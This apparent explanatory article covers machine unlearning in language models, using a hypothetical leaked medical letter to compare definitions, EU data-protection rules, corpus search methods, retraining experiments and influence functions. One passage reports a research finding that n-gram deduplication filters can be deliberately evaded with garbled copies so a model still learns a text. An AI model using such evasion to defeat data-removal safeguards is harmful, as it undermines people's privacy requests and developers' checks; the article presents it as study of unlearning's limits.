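# Verifying machine unlearning when removed content survives in summaries and paraphrases

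## What it means to remove knowledge from a language model

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never learned from certain data, such as a patient's diagnosis, a copyrighted novel, or laboratory know-how that would help someone build a weapon. Interest in the idea dates from around 2016, according to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024). The European Union had just written a "right to be forgotten" into law, and researchers wanted a way to honour it without throwing away a whole model each time one person asked. When chatbots arrived, people began to propose the same methods for copyright and safety.

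Content worth removing seldom appears in only one place. Newspapers quote a leaked letter, bloggers summarise it, and documents that never mention it may contain enough information to infer its contents. If a developer deletes only the letter, the model may well retain the knowledge. Whether anyone can verify removal depends on what counts as removal, and unlearning researchers disagree about that.

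### Why there is no row to delete

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers set these numbers by training the model on a collection of text called the training corpus. For a large model, the corpus includes much of the public web, along with books, code and other material.

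Training repeats one small operation an enormous number of times. The training program takes some passages from the corpus and computes the loss, which is higher when the model gave less probability to the tokens that actually came next. For a passage x, the loss is L(θ; x) = −Σ log p(next token | the text before it), where θ stands for all the model's weights. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing θ with θ − η∇L, where η is a small step size. After enough of these steps, the model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", although nobody entered that fact into the weights directly.

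Training a language model on one passage slightly changes nearly all of its weights, and each later passage adjusts the weights left by the earlier ones. The weights that help produce one fact also help produce many others. Removing a fact is therefore unlike deleting a patient's diagnosis from a hospital database, which leaves the other records unchanged. The French data protection authority, CNIL, accepts in its guidance sheet *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024) that developers generally cannot identify the weights that correspond to a particular person. It notes exceptions among simpler kinds of model, such as support vector machines, whose parameters can directly contain training examples.

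The training corpus, unlike the model, works like a database, in that a developer can find a document and remove it before training. The cleanest remedy is therefore to delete the document and train a new model from scratch. This is often too expensive for today's large models, so most research on unlearning is about finding cheaper methods.

A method that uses less compute needs a forget set, the collection of documents or examples it should remove. The retain set is the material whose effect on the model should stay. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define it as the training corpus D with the forget set F taken out. Under this definition, a newspaper article that quotes the leaked letter falls into the retain set if nobody lists it in the forget set, and the method is then supposed to preserve the article's effect.

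Four methods are common in this field. Gradient ascent reverses the training step on the forget set, adding η∇L where training subtracts it, so that the model gives that text less and less probability. If continued, it also damages the model's other abilities, which gradient difference tries to limit by mixing in ordinary training steps on the retain set. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes negative preference optimisation (NPO) as treating the forget set as examples of unwanted answers and lowering their likelihood while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. NPO's updates shrink as the probability falls, which makes it gentler than plain gradient ascent. Representation misdirection (RMU) changes activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it processes text. It trains the model so that forget-set text produces activations pointing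 in a random direction, while keeping those for retain-set text near their old values.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

All of these methods need a standard of success, which is usually the model that the developer would have obtained by retraining without the forget set. But the initial weights and the order of the documents are random, so two training runs on the same corpus produce different models. A definition of successful unlearning therefore has to compare the probability distributions over the models that unlearning and retraining could produce.

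Exact unlearning is a procedure whose result has the same distribution as retraining without the forget set. Retraining itself qualifies. So do some designs that plan for deletion, such as splitting the corpus into slices and training a separate component on each, so that a deletion means retraining only one component. Bogen and colleagues point out that nobody can fit such a design to an existing model, such as Meta's Llama 3 405B.

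Approximate unlearning changes the weights of an existing model so that it comes close to the retrained one. "Close" needs a measure, and a common choice borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation can reveal about any one record in its input. The measure has two parameters, ε and δ. Take any set S of possible outcomes, such as "the model names the patient's illness when asked". The condition is that

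Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ,

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. In words: whatever outcome an observer cares to pick, unlearning and retraining must produce it with nearly equal probability, where "nearly" allows a factor of e^ε and a further slack of δ. With both at zero, the condition turns into exact unlearning.

For example, suppose ε is 0.1, which makes the factor about 1.105, and δ is 0.01. If retraining yields a model that names the illness in 20 runs out of 100, the unlearning procedure must yield such a model in about 17 to 23 runs out of 100. But if retraining yields such a model in 95 runs out of 100, because the illness appears elsewhere in the corpus, the unlearning procedure must do so in about 93 to 96. A procedure whose models never named the illness would fail the test, because the definition measures distance from the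 retrained model and doesn't limit what that model can state.

In practice, the definition is mostly an aspiration for language models. Bogen and colleagues note that nearly all methods with a proof come from older kinds of machine learning, such as classifiers with a short list of possible outputs, and do not carry over directly. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU have no such proof. Yoon and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as suppression, which makes a model less likely to state something that its weights still encode. They classify methods that distort activations separately, as obfuscation.

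### The clinic letter

To distinguish the alternatives, suppose a clinic's files leak onto the web. In one letter, a neurologist, Dr Amsel, tells a family doctor that Nora Feld, a town councillor, has multiple sclerosis. A developer scrapes the letter and seven related documents into a training corpus.

Four of the seven restate what the letter says. A newspaper article quotes the sentence with the diagnosis. An online biography of Feld summarises the letter in a line, and a blog post paraphrases it without reusing any of its phrases. A forum thread about whether the newspaper should have printed the story mentions the illness by name. All four are derivative texts, which are documents other than the original that quote, summarise, paraphrase or discuss the removed content.

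The other three documents only imply the diagnosis. The hospital's website describes Dr Amsel's Thursday clinic as open only to people with multiple sclerosis. The council's minutes excuse Feld from certain meetings because she attends that clinic. In a magazine interview, Feld mentions numb fingers and a month of blurred vision but gives no cause. None of these three documents were based on the letter, and all of them would exist if it had never leaked.

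Feld now asks the developer to remove the letter. The developer could judge success against either of two models. The document-removed reference is a model trained from scratch without the letter but with the seven other documents still in the corpus. The content-removed reference is a model trained from scratch without the letter or any text that restates or implies it, which excludes all eight documents. The document-removed reference may well answer "multiple sclerosis" when someone asks about Feld's health, since four documents state it plainly. The content-removed reference can only guess, as it would for any other councillor.

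A developer who reports that a model has "unlearned" the letter could be making any of three claims. The influence claim is that the named document no longer affects the weights. The output claim is that the model no longer produces the content when people use it. The availability claim is that no one can get the knowledge from the model at all, whether by rephrasing the question, inspecting the activations or training the model a little further. The table compares different models on each claim.

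| Model | Influence of the letter gone? | Illness absent from outputs? | Illness unavailable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | No | No | No |
| Original model behind an output filter | No | For the prompts that the filter catches | No |
| Document-removed reference | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Document-removed reference behind an output filter | Yes | For the prompts that the filter catches | Probably not |
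| Content-removed reference | Yes | Yes, apart from guesses | Yes, apart from guesses |

The document-removed reference satisfies the influence claim perfectly, with ε and δ both at zero, because it was trained without the letter. It can still fail the availability claim as badly as the original model did. A developer who deleted the four restatements as well as the letter would have a model somewhere between the two references. It would take an experiment to find out whether that model could combine the hospital page and the council minutes.

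Even the content-removed reference can reveal personal information by inferring it from a prompt. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without any of a person's records. When a user types in some facts about that person, the model correctly infers the person's health status from general patterns it learned from similar people. Anyone who pasted the council minutes and the hospital page into a prompt would get much the same result for Feld. It seems odd to call this a failure of unlearning, since the user supplied the evidence. The CNIL takes a similar view of legal responsibility. If the model infers personal data from what the user typed, and its "memory" plays no part, the user is responsible for that data, not the provider.

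### The dispute over the word

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for the influence claim. They say a method unlearns a forget set if the result is indistinguishable, or nearly so, from a model retrained without that set. They want another name for everything else that papers now call unlearning, including training a model to refuse certain questions and overwriting a fact with a false one. They accept that if the same information appears elsewhere in the corpus, a correctly unlearned model should still be able to give the answer, because the retrained model can.

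The best argument for this definition is that it leaves nothing to personal judgment. Once someone has listed the forget set, both the goal and the standard for measuring success are fixed. Wider goals always require someone to decide what they cover. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, someone has to decide whether it should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital. If it must forget Stephen King, someone has to decide whether that includes the films other people made from his books. Two careful people will decide differently, so their results will not be comparable.

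The definition can also be stricter than other tests. Yoon and colleagues consider a developer who trains a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by a rival's model. A later version that refuses every question from the unauthorised data would pass most tests. It would still fail by their standard if that data helped it solve other hard problems that a model retrained without it could not.

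Yoon and colleagues describe answers drawn from the rest of the corpus as answers from authorised data. That is reasonable for a fact that independent sources have good reason to publish, but the word "authorised" doesn't fit the clinic case, where nobody authorised the blog post or the biography. These texts count as legitimate only because Feld did not know about them when she made her list. Yoon and colleagues could consistently reply that she should put them in the forget set, but then whoever compiles the set has to find every such text.

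Xu and colleagues start from the same traditional definition and draw nearly the opposite conclusion. The definition speaks of removing the influence of a sample, they observe, and most methods only remove the sample. Where the corpus contains similar samples, part of the influence is shared, and this part has to go as well. They put the point in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. For a target sample x, a similar sample y and a model M,

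I(y; M) = I(y; M | x) + I(x; y; M).

The last term is the information about the model that the two samples share. If it is positive, y adds less information about the model once x is known. A model that has lost x but kept y therefore still depends on x indirectly.

This proof is thin. Xu and colleagues take the last term to be positive because the samples are similar, and the conclusion follows immediately. Shared information also differs from causal influence, so a model trained without the letter can still carry information about it from the newspaper article. The clinic case offers a better argument for their position. The four restatements exist only because the letter leaked. If "as if the model had never seen the letter" means "as if the letter had never leaked", the restatements would be removed too, leaving only the three independent documents. That counterfactual is sensible, and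 arguably the one Feld has in mind.

The two camps differ most clearly over retraining from scratch. Xu and colleagues report failures "even for the retraining-from-scratch baseline", which is impossible under Yoon and colleagues' definition because they define success as retraining without the forget set. Xu and colleagues also address the boundary problem that Yoon and colleagues wanted to avoid. They concede that similarity is hard to define exactly, and they count as similar whatever a clustering procedure groups together.

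Bogen and colleagues use "unlearning" loosely and split it into two goals, removing training data and suppressing outputs. They argue that neither can substitute for the other. Their most useful evidence is an image generator called CommonCanvas. Its developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, so its corpus contained no unlicensed copies of Disney's drawings. It still produces a recognisable Mickey Mouse when prompted with "Mickey Mouse", because the licensed pictures include people's own photographs that show the character. CommonCanvas is in effect a real example of a document-removed reference, and the photographs are its derivative texts.

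Suppression also falls short. A filter that blocks Feld's diagnosis has to recognise it, so the developer must keep the fact she wanted removed. The filter is also outside the model, so anyone who obtains the weights can run them without it.

The three groups hardly disagree on the main facts. All of them would expect the document-removed reference model to output Feld's illness if enough restatements stayed in the corpus, but they differ over whether to call this success. Yoon and colleagues are right that a result means little until its author names the reference model, and they would accept the word "unlearning" with a qualifier if the qualifier came with a stated guarantee. But people who ask for removal mostly care about a fact, and the reference Yoon and colleagues chose only tests whether a document's influence is gone. The content-removed reference is more relevant to these people,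 although it is hard to decide which texts imply the fact and must be removed.

### What the law requires for private facts

The main legal source is *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under Article 17, a person can require a controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process data) to erase "personal data concerning him or her without undue delay". The person needs one of six grounds, such as that the processing was unlawful or that they have withdrawn the consent it relied on.

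As worded, the right to erasure applies to data about a person, whichever document contains it. The newspaper article and the biography in the developer's corpus concern Feld as much as the letter does. There are exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information. A newspaper could invoke this exception for its own article, but it is much less clear whether a developer who scraped the article could. Article 17 also requires a controller that made the data public to take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that the person wants links, copies and replications erased. The controller does not have to track down the copies itself.

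The right to have data erased from a corpus does not cover the hospital's page about the Thursday clinic, because that page is not about Feld. So even if the developer fully honours the right, the result is not the content-removed reference.

For years it was unsettled whether Article 17 applies to the trained model as well as the corpus, and Bogen and colleagues still described the question as open to debate. At Ireland's request, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, addressed the underlying question in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It found that training data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the GDPR, only if two likelihoods are both insignificant for every person whose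 data was used to train it: that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model, and that someone could obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators should judge both against "all the means reasonably likely to be used", taking into account cost, time and available technology, and should test a public model more stringently than one that only employees can access.

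This test is close to the availability claim, but it limits the effort considered. It applies regardless of which document the data came from. The EDPB also mentions data that a model produces by statistical inference, whether accurate or not. On that wording, a model that deduced Feld's illness from the minutes and the hospital page would fail, as would one that had memorised the letter. The board also notes that a model that withstands known attacks has shown resistance only "to those attacks".

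The EDPB gives unlearning only a small place in the Opinion, listing it among optional measures that may help a developer's case. One entry describes "post-training techniques that attempt to remove or suppress personal data", which combines removal and suppression, two goals that Bogen and colleagues separate. The EDPB names stronger remedies for unlawful processing. A regulator can order the erasure of part of the dataset or, if that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, of the whole dataset or the model. The regulator may consider that the developer could retrain the model instead.

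The CNIL took a more practical approach in its 2024 guidance, asking developers who still hold the training data to consider retraining unless the burden would be disproportionate, which depends mainly on how sensitive the data is and how much harm its disclosure would do. Developers may collect requests and retrain periodically. They normally have one month to answer a request, which can be extended by two months. According to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, the final version adds that where retraining would be disproportionate, developers must put robust filters on the outputs, preferably general rules against producing personal data rather than a blacklist of the people who complained. For Feld, this means a regulator could accept the output claim where meeting the availability claim would be too burdensome.

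The newest text, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), is a draft that the board adopted for public consultation in July 2026, with comments open until 30 October. A leaked letter would usually enter a corpus through scraping. *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a commentary on the law blog Privacy World, credits the board with admitting that developers cannot yet easily make a model unlearn something, but complains that the requirements do not always reflect this.

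### What safety policy requires for hazardous knowledge

Requests to remove dangerous knowledge differ in that no individual has a claim, and there is often no specific document to name. A since-rescinded US executive order, quoted by Bogen and colleagues, describes the worry as a model "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These requests aim to limit what the model can do, regardless of which texts gave it that capability.

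A model retrained without the listed documents is of little use as a reference here. Suppose a developer lists a thousand virology papers as the forget set, and a model retrained without them can still explain the dangerous steps because textbooks and review articles contain the same information. By Yoon and colleagues' definition, a perfectly unlearned model would explain them too. They accept this and conclude that removing such a capability is not machine unlearning. In their view, WMDP, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, therefore measures the suppression of a capability rather than unlearning. Its questions test a proxy for hazardous knowledge, harmless material that correlates with dangerous expertise, so that researchers can publish them.

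The content-removed reference fits the goal better, but it is much harder to specify for hazardous knowledge than in Feld's case, where eight documents bear on her diagnosis. Bogen and colleagues note that the formula for a toxic molecule can follow from an ordinary school chemistry course, so a developer who removed every text that implied it would have to remove school chemistry. A few items, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, are dangerous enough in themselves to remove from a corpus, but most of the hazard comes from combinations of harmless texts.

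Whether Feld's diagnosis is available from a model depends little on who is asking, but how much a model helps someone make a weapon depends on what that person already has. Bogen and colleagues imagine a user who has most of a recipe from another source and is missing one reaction. The model supplies that reaction, and its answer, read by itself, is harmless chemistry.

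## Finding copies, quotations and summaries in a training corpus

Feld named one letter in the request, but unlearning methods and retraining from scratch both require a list of documents or passages to remove. Somebody has to turn the request into that list. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) call this step forget set curation in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* and point out that most unlearning research skips it by starting from a supplied forget set.

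The developer uses the text that someone wants forgotten as a query in one or more searches of the corpus, then decides how many results to select. The developer either deletes the selected documents before retraining the model or gives excerpts from them to an unlearning method. A search may match documents by identical wording, shared vocabulary or similar meaning. Requests to remove hazardous knowledge often include no text to search for, so developers tend to use classifiers that sort documents by topic instead.

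### Matching exact wording

An exact search finds every place where a given string occurs in the corpus. Reading terabytes of text for each query would take far too long, so the developer first builds an index. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, used a suffix array. Their program joins all the documents into one long string and alphabetically sorts its suffixes, which are the stretches of text from each starting point to the end. For the string "banana", the sorted list is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". Suffixes that begin with the same string are always next to each other, as "ana" and "anana" are here, so one pass through the list finds every repetition. In C4, a public web corpus, the program found one 61-word sentence about wedding design 61,036 times.

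A full suffix array takes several times as much space as the text it indexes. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) cut the index to 44% of the size of the corpus by storing only every 32nd entry and a compressed rearrangement of the text, from which the program computes the missing entries. They indexed 46 terabytes of web text in 50 days on a single machine. Counting the occurrences of a short string takes less than half a second, and fetching a document that contains it takes a few seconds.

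A changed capital letter or line break prevents an exact match, so developers look for shorter overlaps called n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-source language models, describes a scan of all the training data for 8-grams from 208 benchmarks, the standard tests used to score models. Matches appeared in at most 0.026% of the documents in any dataset. The report states that the scan will not find paraphrased or translated test questions.

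In the clinic case, an exact search for the letter's sentences finds the newspaper article but misses the biography, the blog post and the forum thread. Searching for the name "Nora Feld" instead would return almost everything written about her, most of it council business, and would still miss the hospital's page, which doesn't mention her.

### Keywords and near-copies

BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, scores each document by the words it shares with the query. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less to the score, and the formula corrects for document length. It ignores word order. With the letter as the query, words such as "Feld" and "sclerosis" should bring up the biography and the forum thread, although neither copies a phrase. A blog post about "the councillor's nerve disease" would score badly. BM25 also ranks documents but does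 not determine which of them match, so the developer has to decide how far down the ranking to look.

Near-duplicate detection compares whole documents. Lee and colleagues represent two documents by their sets of 5-grams, A and B, and calculate the Jaccard index, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, which is the share of all their 5-grams that they have in common. No one can compare every pair of documents in a large corpus, so a technique called MinHash reduces each document to a short numerical signature and picks out pairs whose signatures agree. In the version that Lee and colleagues used, a pair with Jaccard index s goes on to a closer comparison with probability

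1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰.

This probability is over 99% for s = 0.8, about 30% for s = 0.7 and under 0.1% for s = 0.5. MinHash is good at finding pages built from a template, such as two flight advertisements that differ only in the destination and dates.

The Jaccard index, computed on five-word runs, is useless for finding quotations. If a 300-word letter and a 900-word newspaper article share only a 14-word sentence, they have 10 runs in common out of 1,182 different runs in total, which gives an index below 0.01.

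Near-copies matter because a model learns almost as much from them as from exact copies. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted ten versions of a 100-token passage into a book and trained a small model further on the result, repeating this for 100 passages. They then applied membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to predict whether a given text was in its training data. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a passage from the training data above one that was absent, so 0.5 is chance. Ten identical copies gave 0.90, a single copy gave 0.59, and ten versions with four tokens replaced in each gave 0.87. A filter that deletes repeated runs of 50 tokens, a common threshold, misses near-copies with four evenly spaced replacements. In The Pile, a widely used public corpus, almost 30% of the repeated passages had at least one near-copy of this kind.

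### Searching by meaning

Semantic search uses a model to convert each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, or vector. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The search returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for equivalents of the programming problems in two benchmarks. A language model judged whether each close match was equivalent. They found equivalents for all the problems in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of those in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. Text matching would have removed hardly any of these equivalents. On CodeForces, the best single method caught 6.5% of the pairs of a problem and its equivalent, and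 all five methods tried caught 10.9% between them. On MBPP, seven methods together caught 0.6%. The judge counted a more general problem as equivalent to a specific one, which is looser than paraphrase, so these figures may overstate how badly text matching does on ordinary restatements.

The search took a lot of computation and was still incomplete. Embedding 260 gigabytes of text took two days on eight high-end processors, which covered only 1% of the pretraining data plus the smaller datasets from later stages of training. The judge assessed only matches in the top 0.1% by similarity. Spiesberger and colleagues checked its judgments by hand and found that it had missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem formed part of the other. The results also depended on how far down the ranked matches they looked, because the closest match was an equivalent for only 28.4% of the CodeForces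 problems.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that embeddings also have a mathematical limit, because the length of the vectors restricts which sets of documents any query can return together as its top results. Leading embedding models failed their test even though its queries were very simple. A developer therefore can't assume that some query would return all eight documents about Feld's illness at once.

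Documents that only imply a fact are even harder to find. *ImpliRet* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tests search methods on simple questions whose answers take a small inference from the document. For "Who was in the UK?", the right document might say that Lenna was at Big Ben. BM25 scored 12.2 and the best embedding model 14.9, on a scale where 100 means the right document always comes first and 0 means it never reaches the top ten.

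A language model that reads the documents does better. Given only the right document, OpenAI's o4-mini recovered 92.7% of the words in the answer, though this fell to 55.5% when Taghavi and colleagues mixed the document with 29 similar ones. Newer models would probably do better, and a developer with enough money could have one read the corpus a document at a time. But each document in *ImpliRet* implies its fact on its own, whereas the council minutes reveal Feld's diagnosis only to someone who has also seen the hospital's page.

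The table shows what each search would probably find with the letter as the query.

| Document | Exact search | BM25 | Near-duplicate detection | Semantic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper article with quotation | Found | Found | Missed | Probably found |
| Biography with one-line summary | Missed | Probably found | Missed | Found if the developer embeds short passages |
| Blog post with paraphrase | Missed | Depends on shared words | Missed | Probably found |
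| Forum thread | Missed | Probably found | Missed | Probably found |
| Hospital's clinic page | Missed | Among many pages about the illness | Missed | Among many pages about the illness |
| Council minutes | Missed | Ranked low | Missed | Probably missed |
| Magazine interview | Missed | Ranked low | Missed | Probably missed |

### Measuring how far a text has spread

Jha and colleagues measure how much of a text exists elsewhere in a corpus by its coverage, the share of its words that lie inside an n-gram found in the corpus. For a text w of m words, a corpus C and a minimum run of N words,

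cov(w; C) = (1/m) · Σⱼ 1[word j lies in a run of at least N words of w that occurs in C],

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the letter contains the 14-word sentence "I saw Nora Feld on Thursday and can confirm that she has multiple sclerosis". While the newspaper article is in the corpus, the sentence's coverage is 100%, because the article quotes all of it. The developer then deletes the letter and the article. A job reference for another person still contains the words "and can confirm that she has", and no other run of five or more words from the sentence remains in the corpus. That run has six of the 14 words, so coverage is 43% for N = 5 and zero for N = 7. The 43% comes entirely from the job reference, which reveals nothing about Feld. The blog post reveals her diagnosis but doesn't raise the coverage.

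Jha and colleagues apply this measure to 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 charts of 1970 to 2025 and to 50 books in their CleanSlate benchmark. Their main example, "Never Gonna Give You Up", has coverage of 94.2% at five words and 56.4% at 25 words in a corpus from the middle stage of Olmo 3's training, with matches from at least 147 documents. Besides lyrics pages, these include a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob, a programming forum where someone used the lines as filler, and a review of a sandwich. The median work in CleanSlate matched 119 documents, even though the researchers sampled at most 20 for each matching passage.

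New songs spread quickly. Morgan Wallen released "Smile" on the last day of 2024, and in a web crawl from January 2025, 50-word matches already covered 100% of its lyrics.

Some songs also overlap with older text. "Red Terror" by The Weeknd has about 20% coverage at seven words in a corpus that predates it, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. A developer who deleted every match would delete the poem too. Jha and colleagues also found that older models could correctly continue passages of another 2025 song, "Drive", apparently because the chorus is so repetitive. A correct continuation is therefore weak evidence that a model has seen the song.

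### Using search results as a forget set

Jha and colleagues then tested whether search results make a usable forget set. They divided each work into overlapping windows, each with a 100-character prompt and a 100-character continuation. A window counted as extractable if the model gave the exact continuation a probability of at least 0.001. For each of six models, they chose up to 50 works that the model could partly recite, searched a corpus for matching text and trained the model to unlearn what they found. The aim was to make the chosen works unextractable without affecting other works or factual knowledge about any of the works. Feld, by contrast, wants the fact itself removed.

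The three unlearning methods were SimNPO, UNDIAL and RMU. SimNPO simplifies NPO by removing the comparison with the original model. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate a frozen copy of itself after lowering that copy's score for the correct next token. The table shows the average fall in the number of extractable windows.

| Source of the forget set | Unlearning method | Models | Fall in chosen works | Fall in other works |
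|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining corpus | SimNPO | 6 | 21.4% | 23.4% |
| BM25, mid-training corpus | SimNPO | 6 | 20.5% | 26.1% |
| Exact search, mid-training corpus | SimNPO | 6 | 21.6% | 26.2% |
| BM25, pretraining corpus | RMU | 3 | 32.8% | 35.5% |
| BM25, pretraining corpus | UNDIAL | 3 | 98.2% | 83.5% |
| The evaluation text itself | SimNPO | 6 | 99.4% | 86.3% |

With SimNPO, the forget sets built by search harmed other works slightly more on average than the works they were meant to remove, but the results varied widely. In Olmo 3 32B, the BM25 set from the pretraining corpus cut extractable windows by 43.1% in the chosen works and 30.8% in the others. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 28.9% and 51.2%. Poor search results can't fully explain SimNPO's performance, because UNDIAL used the same forget sets and removed nearly all the extractable windows in the chosen works, though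 it also removed most of those in other works.

The last row of the table comes from a stress test in which Jha and colleagues skipped the search and used the evaluation windows as the forget set. This removed almost all the targeted text, along with most of the extractable text in other works. Average scores on a general reasoning test fell by 15.9 percentage points. UNDIAL, tried on three of the models, left general abilities nearly intact but still cut extractable windows in other works by 84.1%.

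Knowing exactly which text to remove did not make the removal selective. Jha and colleagues suspect that the damage spreads because songs and books share so much wording, but their design allows another explanation. The retain set was text from Wikipedia, so nothing in the training rewarded a model for continuing to recite other songs, and it may have learned to stop reciting lyrics altogether. The forget sets also differed in size. The searches produced about 2,400 to 6,400 windows per model and the stress test 8,000 to 67,000, so the stress test involved many more training steps.

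### Deleting the matches and retraining

Retraining avoids these side effects because the developer deletes the matches from the corpus instead of training an existing model not to reproduce them. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tried this with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it reproduced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 sequences. They then deleted these sequences from the corpus, trained a new model from scratch and repeated the test.

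They did this with several filters. The weakest deleted a 50-token passage only if it was identical to one of the sequences. The others deleted any passage that shared a shorter run of tokens with one. These are the results for the 1.6-billion-parameter model:

| Overlap that triggers deletion | Share of the corpus kept | Sequences still completed |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 tokens | 99.95% | 40.1% |
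| 20 tokens in a row | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens in a row | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens in a row | 69% | 1.1% |

The model in the first row is close to a document-removed reference, because it was trained on near-copies of the deleted sequences but not on the sequences themselves. It could still reproduce two-fifths of the deleted sequences. The strictest filter nearly solved this problem, but it removed about 31% of the corpus, while the sequences themselves make up only 0.02% of it.

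Liu and colleagues attribute the surviving completions to three causes. Some sequences had near-duplicates that the exact-match filter missed. For example, the model could complete the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution because other pages quoted it with an ellipsis or wrote "where in" for "wherein". Others shared shorter runs with text that remained, as when a genealogy site used the same paragraph for every surname. The rest were predictable patterns, such as times tables, the alphabet and numbered lists, which made up a larger share of the survivors as the filter became stricter. Searching the corpus for near-copies was so resource-intensive that the team checked only a few randomly chosen sequences, but they found near-copies of each one. They saw no case in which a model had composed a deleted text from unrelated material.

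Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the exact-match condition while retraining the open model OLMo-2-1B on 210 billion tokens. They removed every verbatim occurrence of 1,000 memorised sequences, and the new model still completed 74.4% of them. Many of the texts that OLMo-2-1B had memorised were software licences and other boilerplate, which exist on the web in many slightly different versions. That may explain why the figure is higher than the original 40%. Bordt and Pawelczyk did not test the stricter filters.

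Neither percentage predicts what would happen with Feld's letter. Both experiments began with text that a model had already memorised, much of it repeated many times on the web, and a letter that leaked once might never be memorised. However, the test detects only exact recitation of 25 tokens, so it would miss a model that revealed Feld's diagnosis in other words.

Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could deliberately evade an n-gram filter. They took texts too recent for existing models to have seen, including a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and made up to 2,000 garbled versions of each. In one variant, they replaced every second token with a random one, so a garbled version could share two consecutive tokens with the original only by chance. After a little further training on these versions, a model with only half a billion parameters could complete Karpathy's post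 word for word.

### What a search can certify

After a deletion, a search can show that no remaining document shares a run of n or more words with the listed texts, under stated rules for capitals, spacing and punctuation. Anyone with access to the corpus can repeat the search to check the result. Few outsiders have that access because many developers don't publish their training data. In practice, Feld would have to rely on the developer's word or on an auditor. If the developer then retrains the model from scratch, the search result also supports the influence claim for the listed documents.

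A semantic search will find some paraphrases, which the developer can delete, but no search can show that none remain. Spiesberger and colleagues measured their judge's errors on 190 pairs that the search had already found, but finding what the search missed would require reading the rest of the corpus. A match also doesn't show that the model learned anything from the matching document. Methods that estimate each document's influence on an answer address that question.

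Implied content is harder still to find. Even a perfect reader who examined the corpus one document at a time would have no reason to delete the hospital's page or the council minutes, since neither reveals Feld's diagnosis by itself.

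## Tracing knowledge to training documents

Suppose a search has found the newspaper article and the forum thread, and the model names Feld's illness when someone asks. The model may have learned the diagnosis from either document, from both or from neither. Data attribution estimates each training document's causal effect on a given output, which is how the output would have changed if the developer had trained the model without that document.

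Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, define the influence of a document z on an answer q as

influence of z on q = average loss on q without z − average loss on q with z.

Each average covers many trained models, and a positive value means that z made the models better at predicting q. If every other document stays in the corpus, the models trained without the letter are document-removed references, so the letter's influence is the gap between them and the original. A method that could predict this gap for any set of documents would let a developer estimate how the content-removed reference would answer without training it.

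### The influence function

Nobody can retrain a model once for each of several billion documents. Influence functions, an idea from robust statistics, estimate the effect from one finished model instead. Koh and Liang brought them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). As Zhu and Cangelosi explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), the influence of z on q is

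I(z, q) = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The training gradient, ∇L(z), has one number per weight and gives the direction in which moving the weights raises the loss on the document. Training moves them the opposite way. The Hessian, H, is a table of second derivatives with a row and a column for each weight. It describes how the average loss over the corpus curves around the current weights. Multiplying the training gradient by the inverse of H converts it into a shift of the weights, which is large in directions where the loss on the corpus hardly changes and small where it rises steeply. The test gradient, ∇L(q), converts that shift into a change in the loss on the answer.

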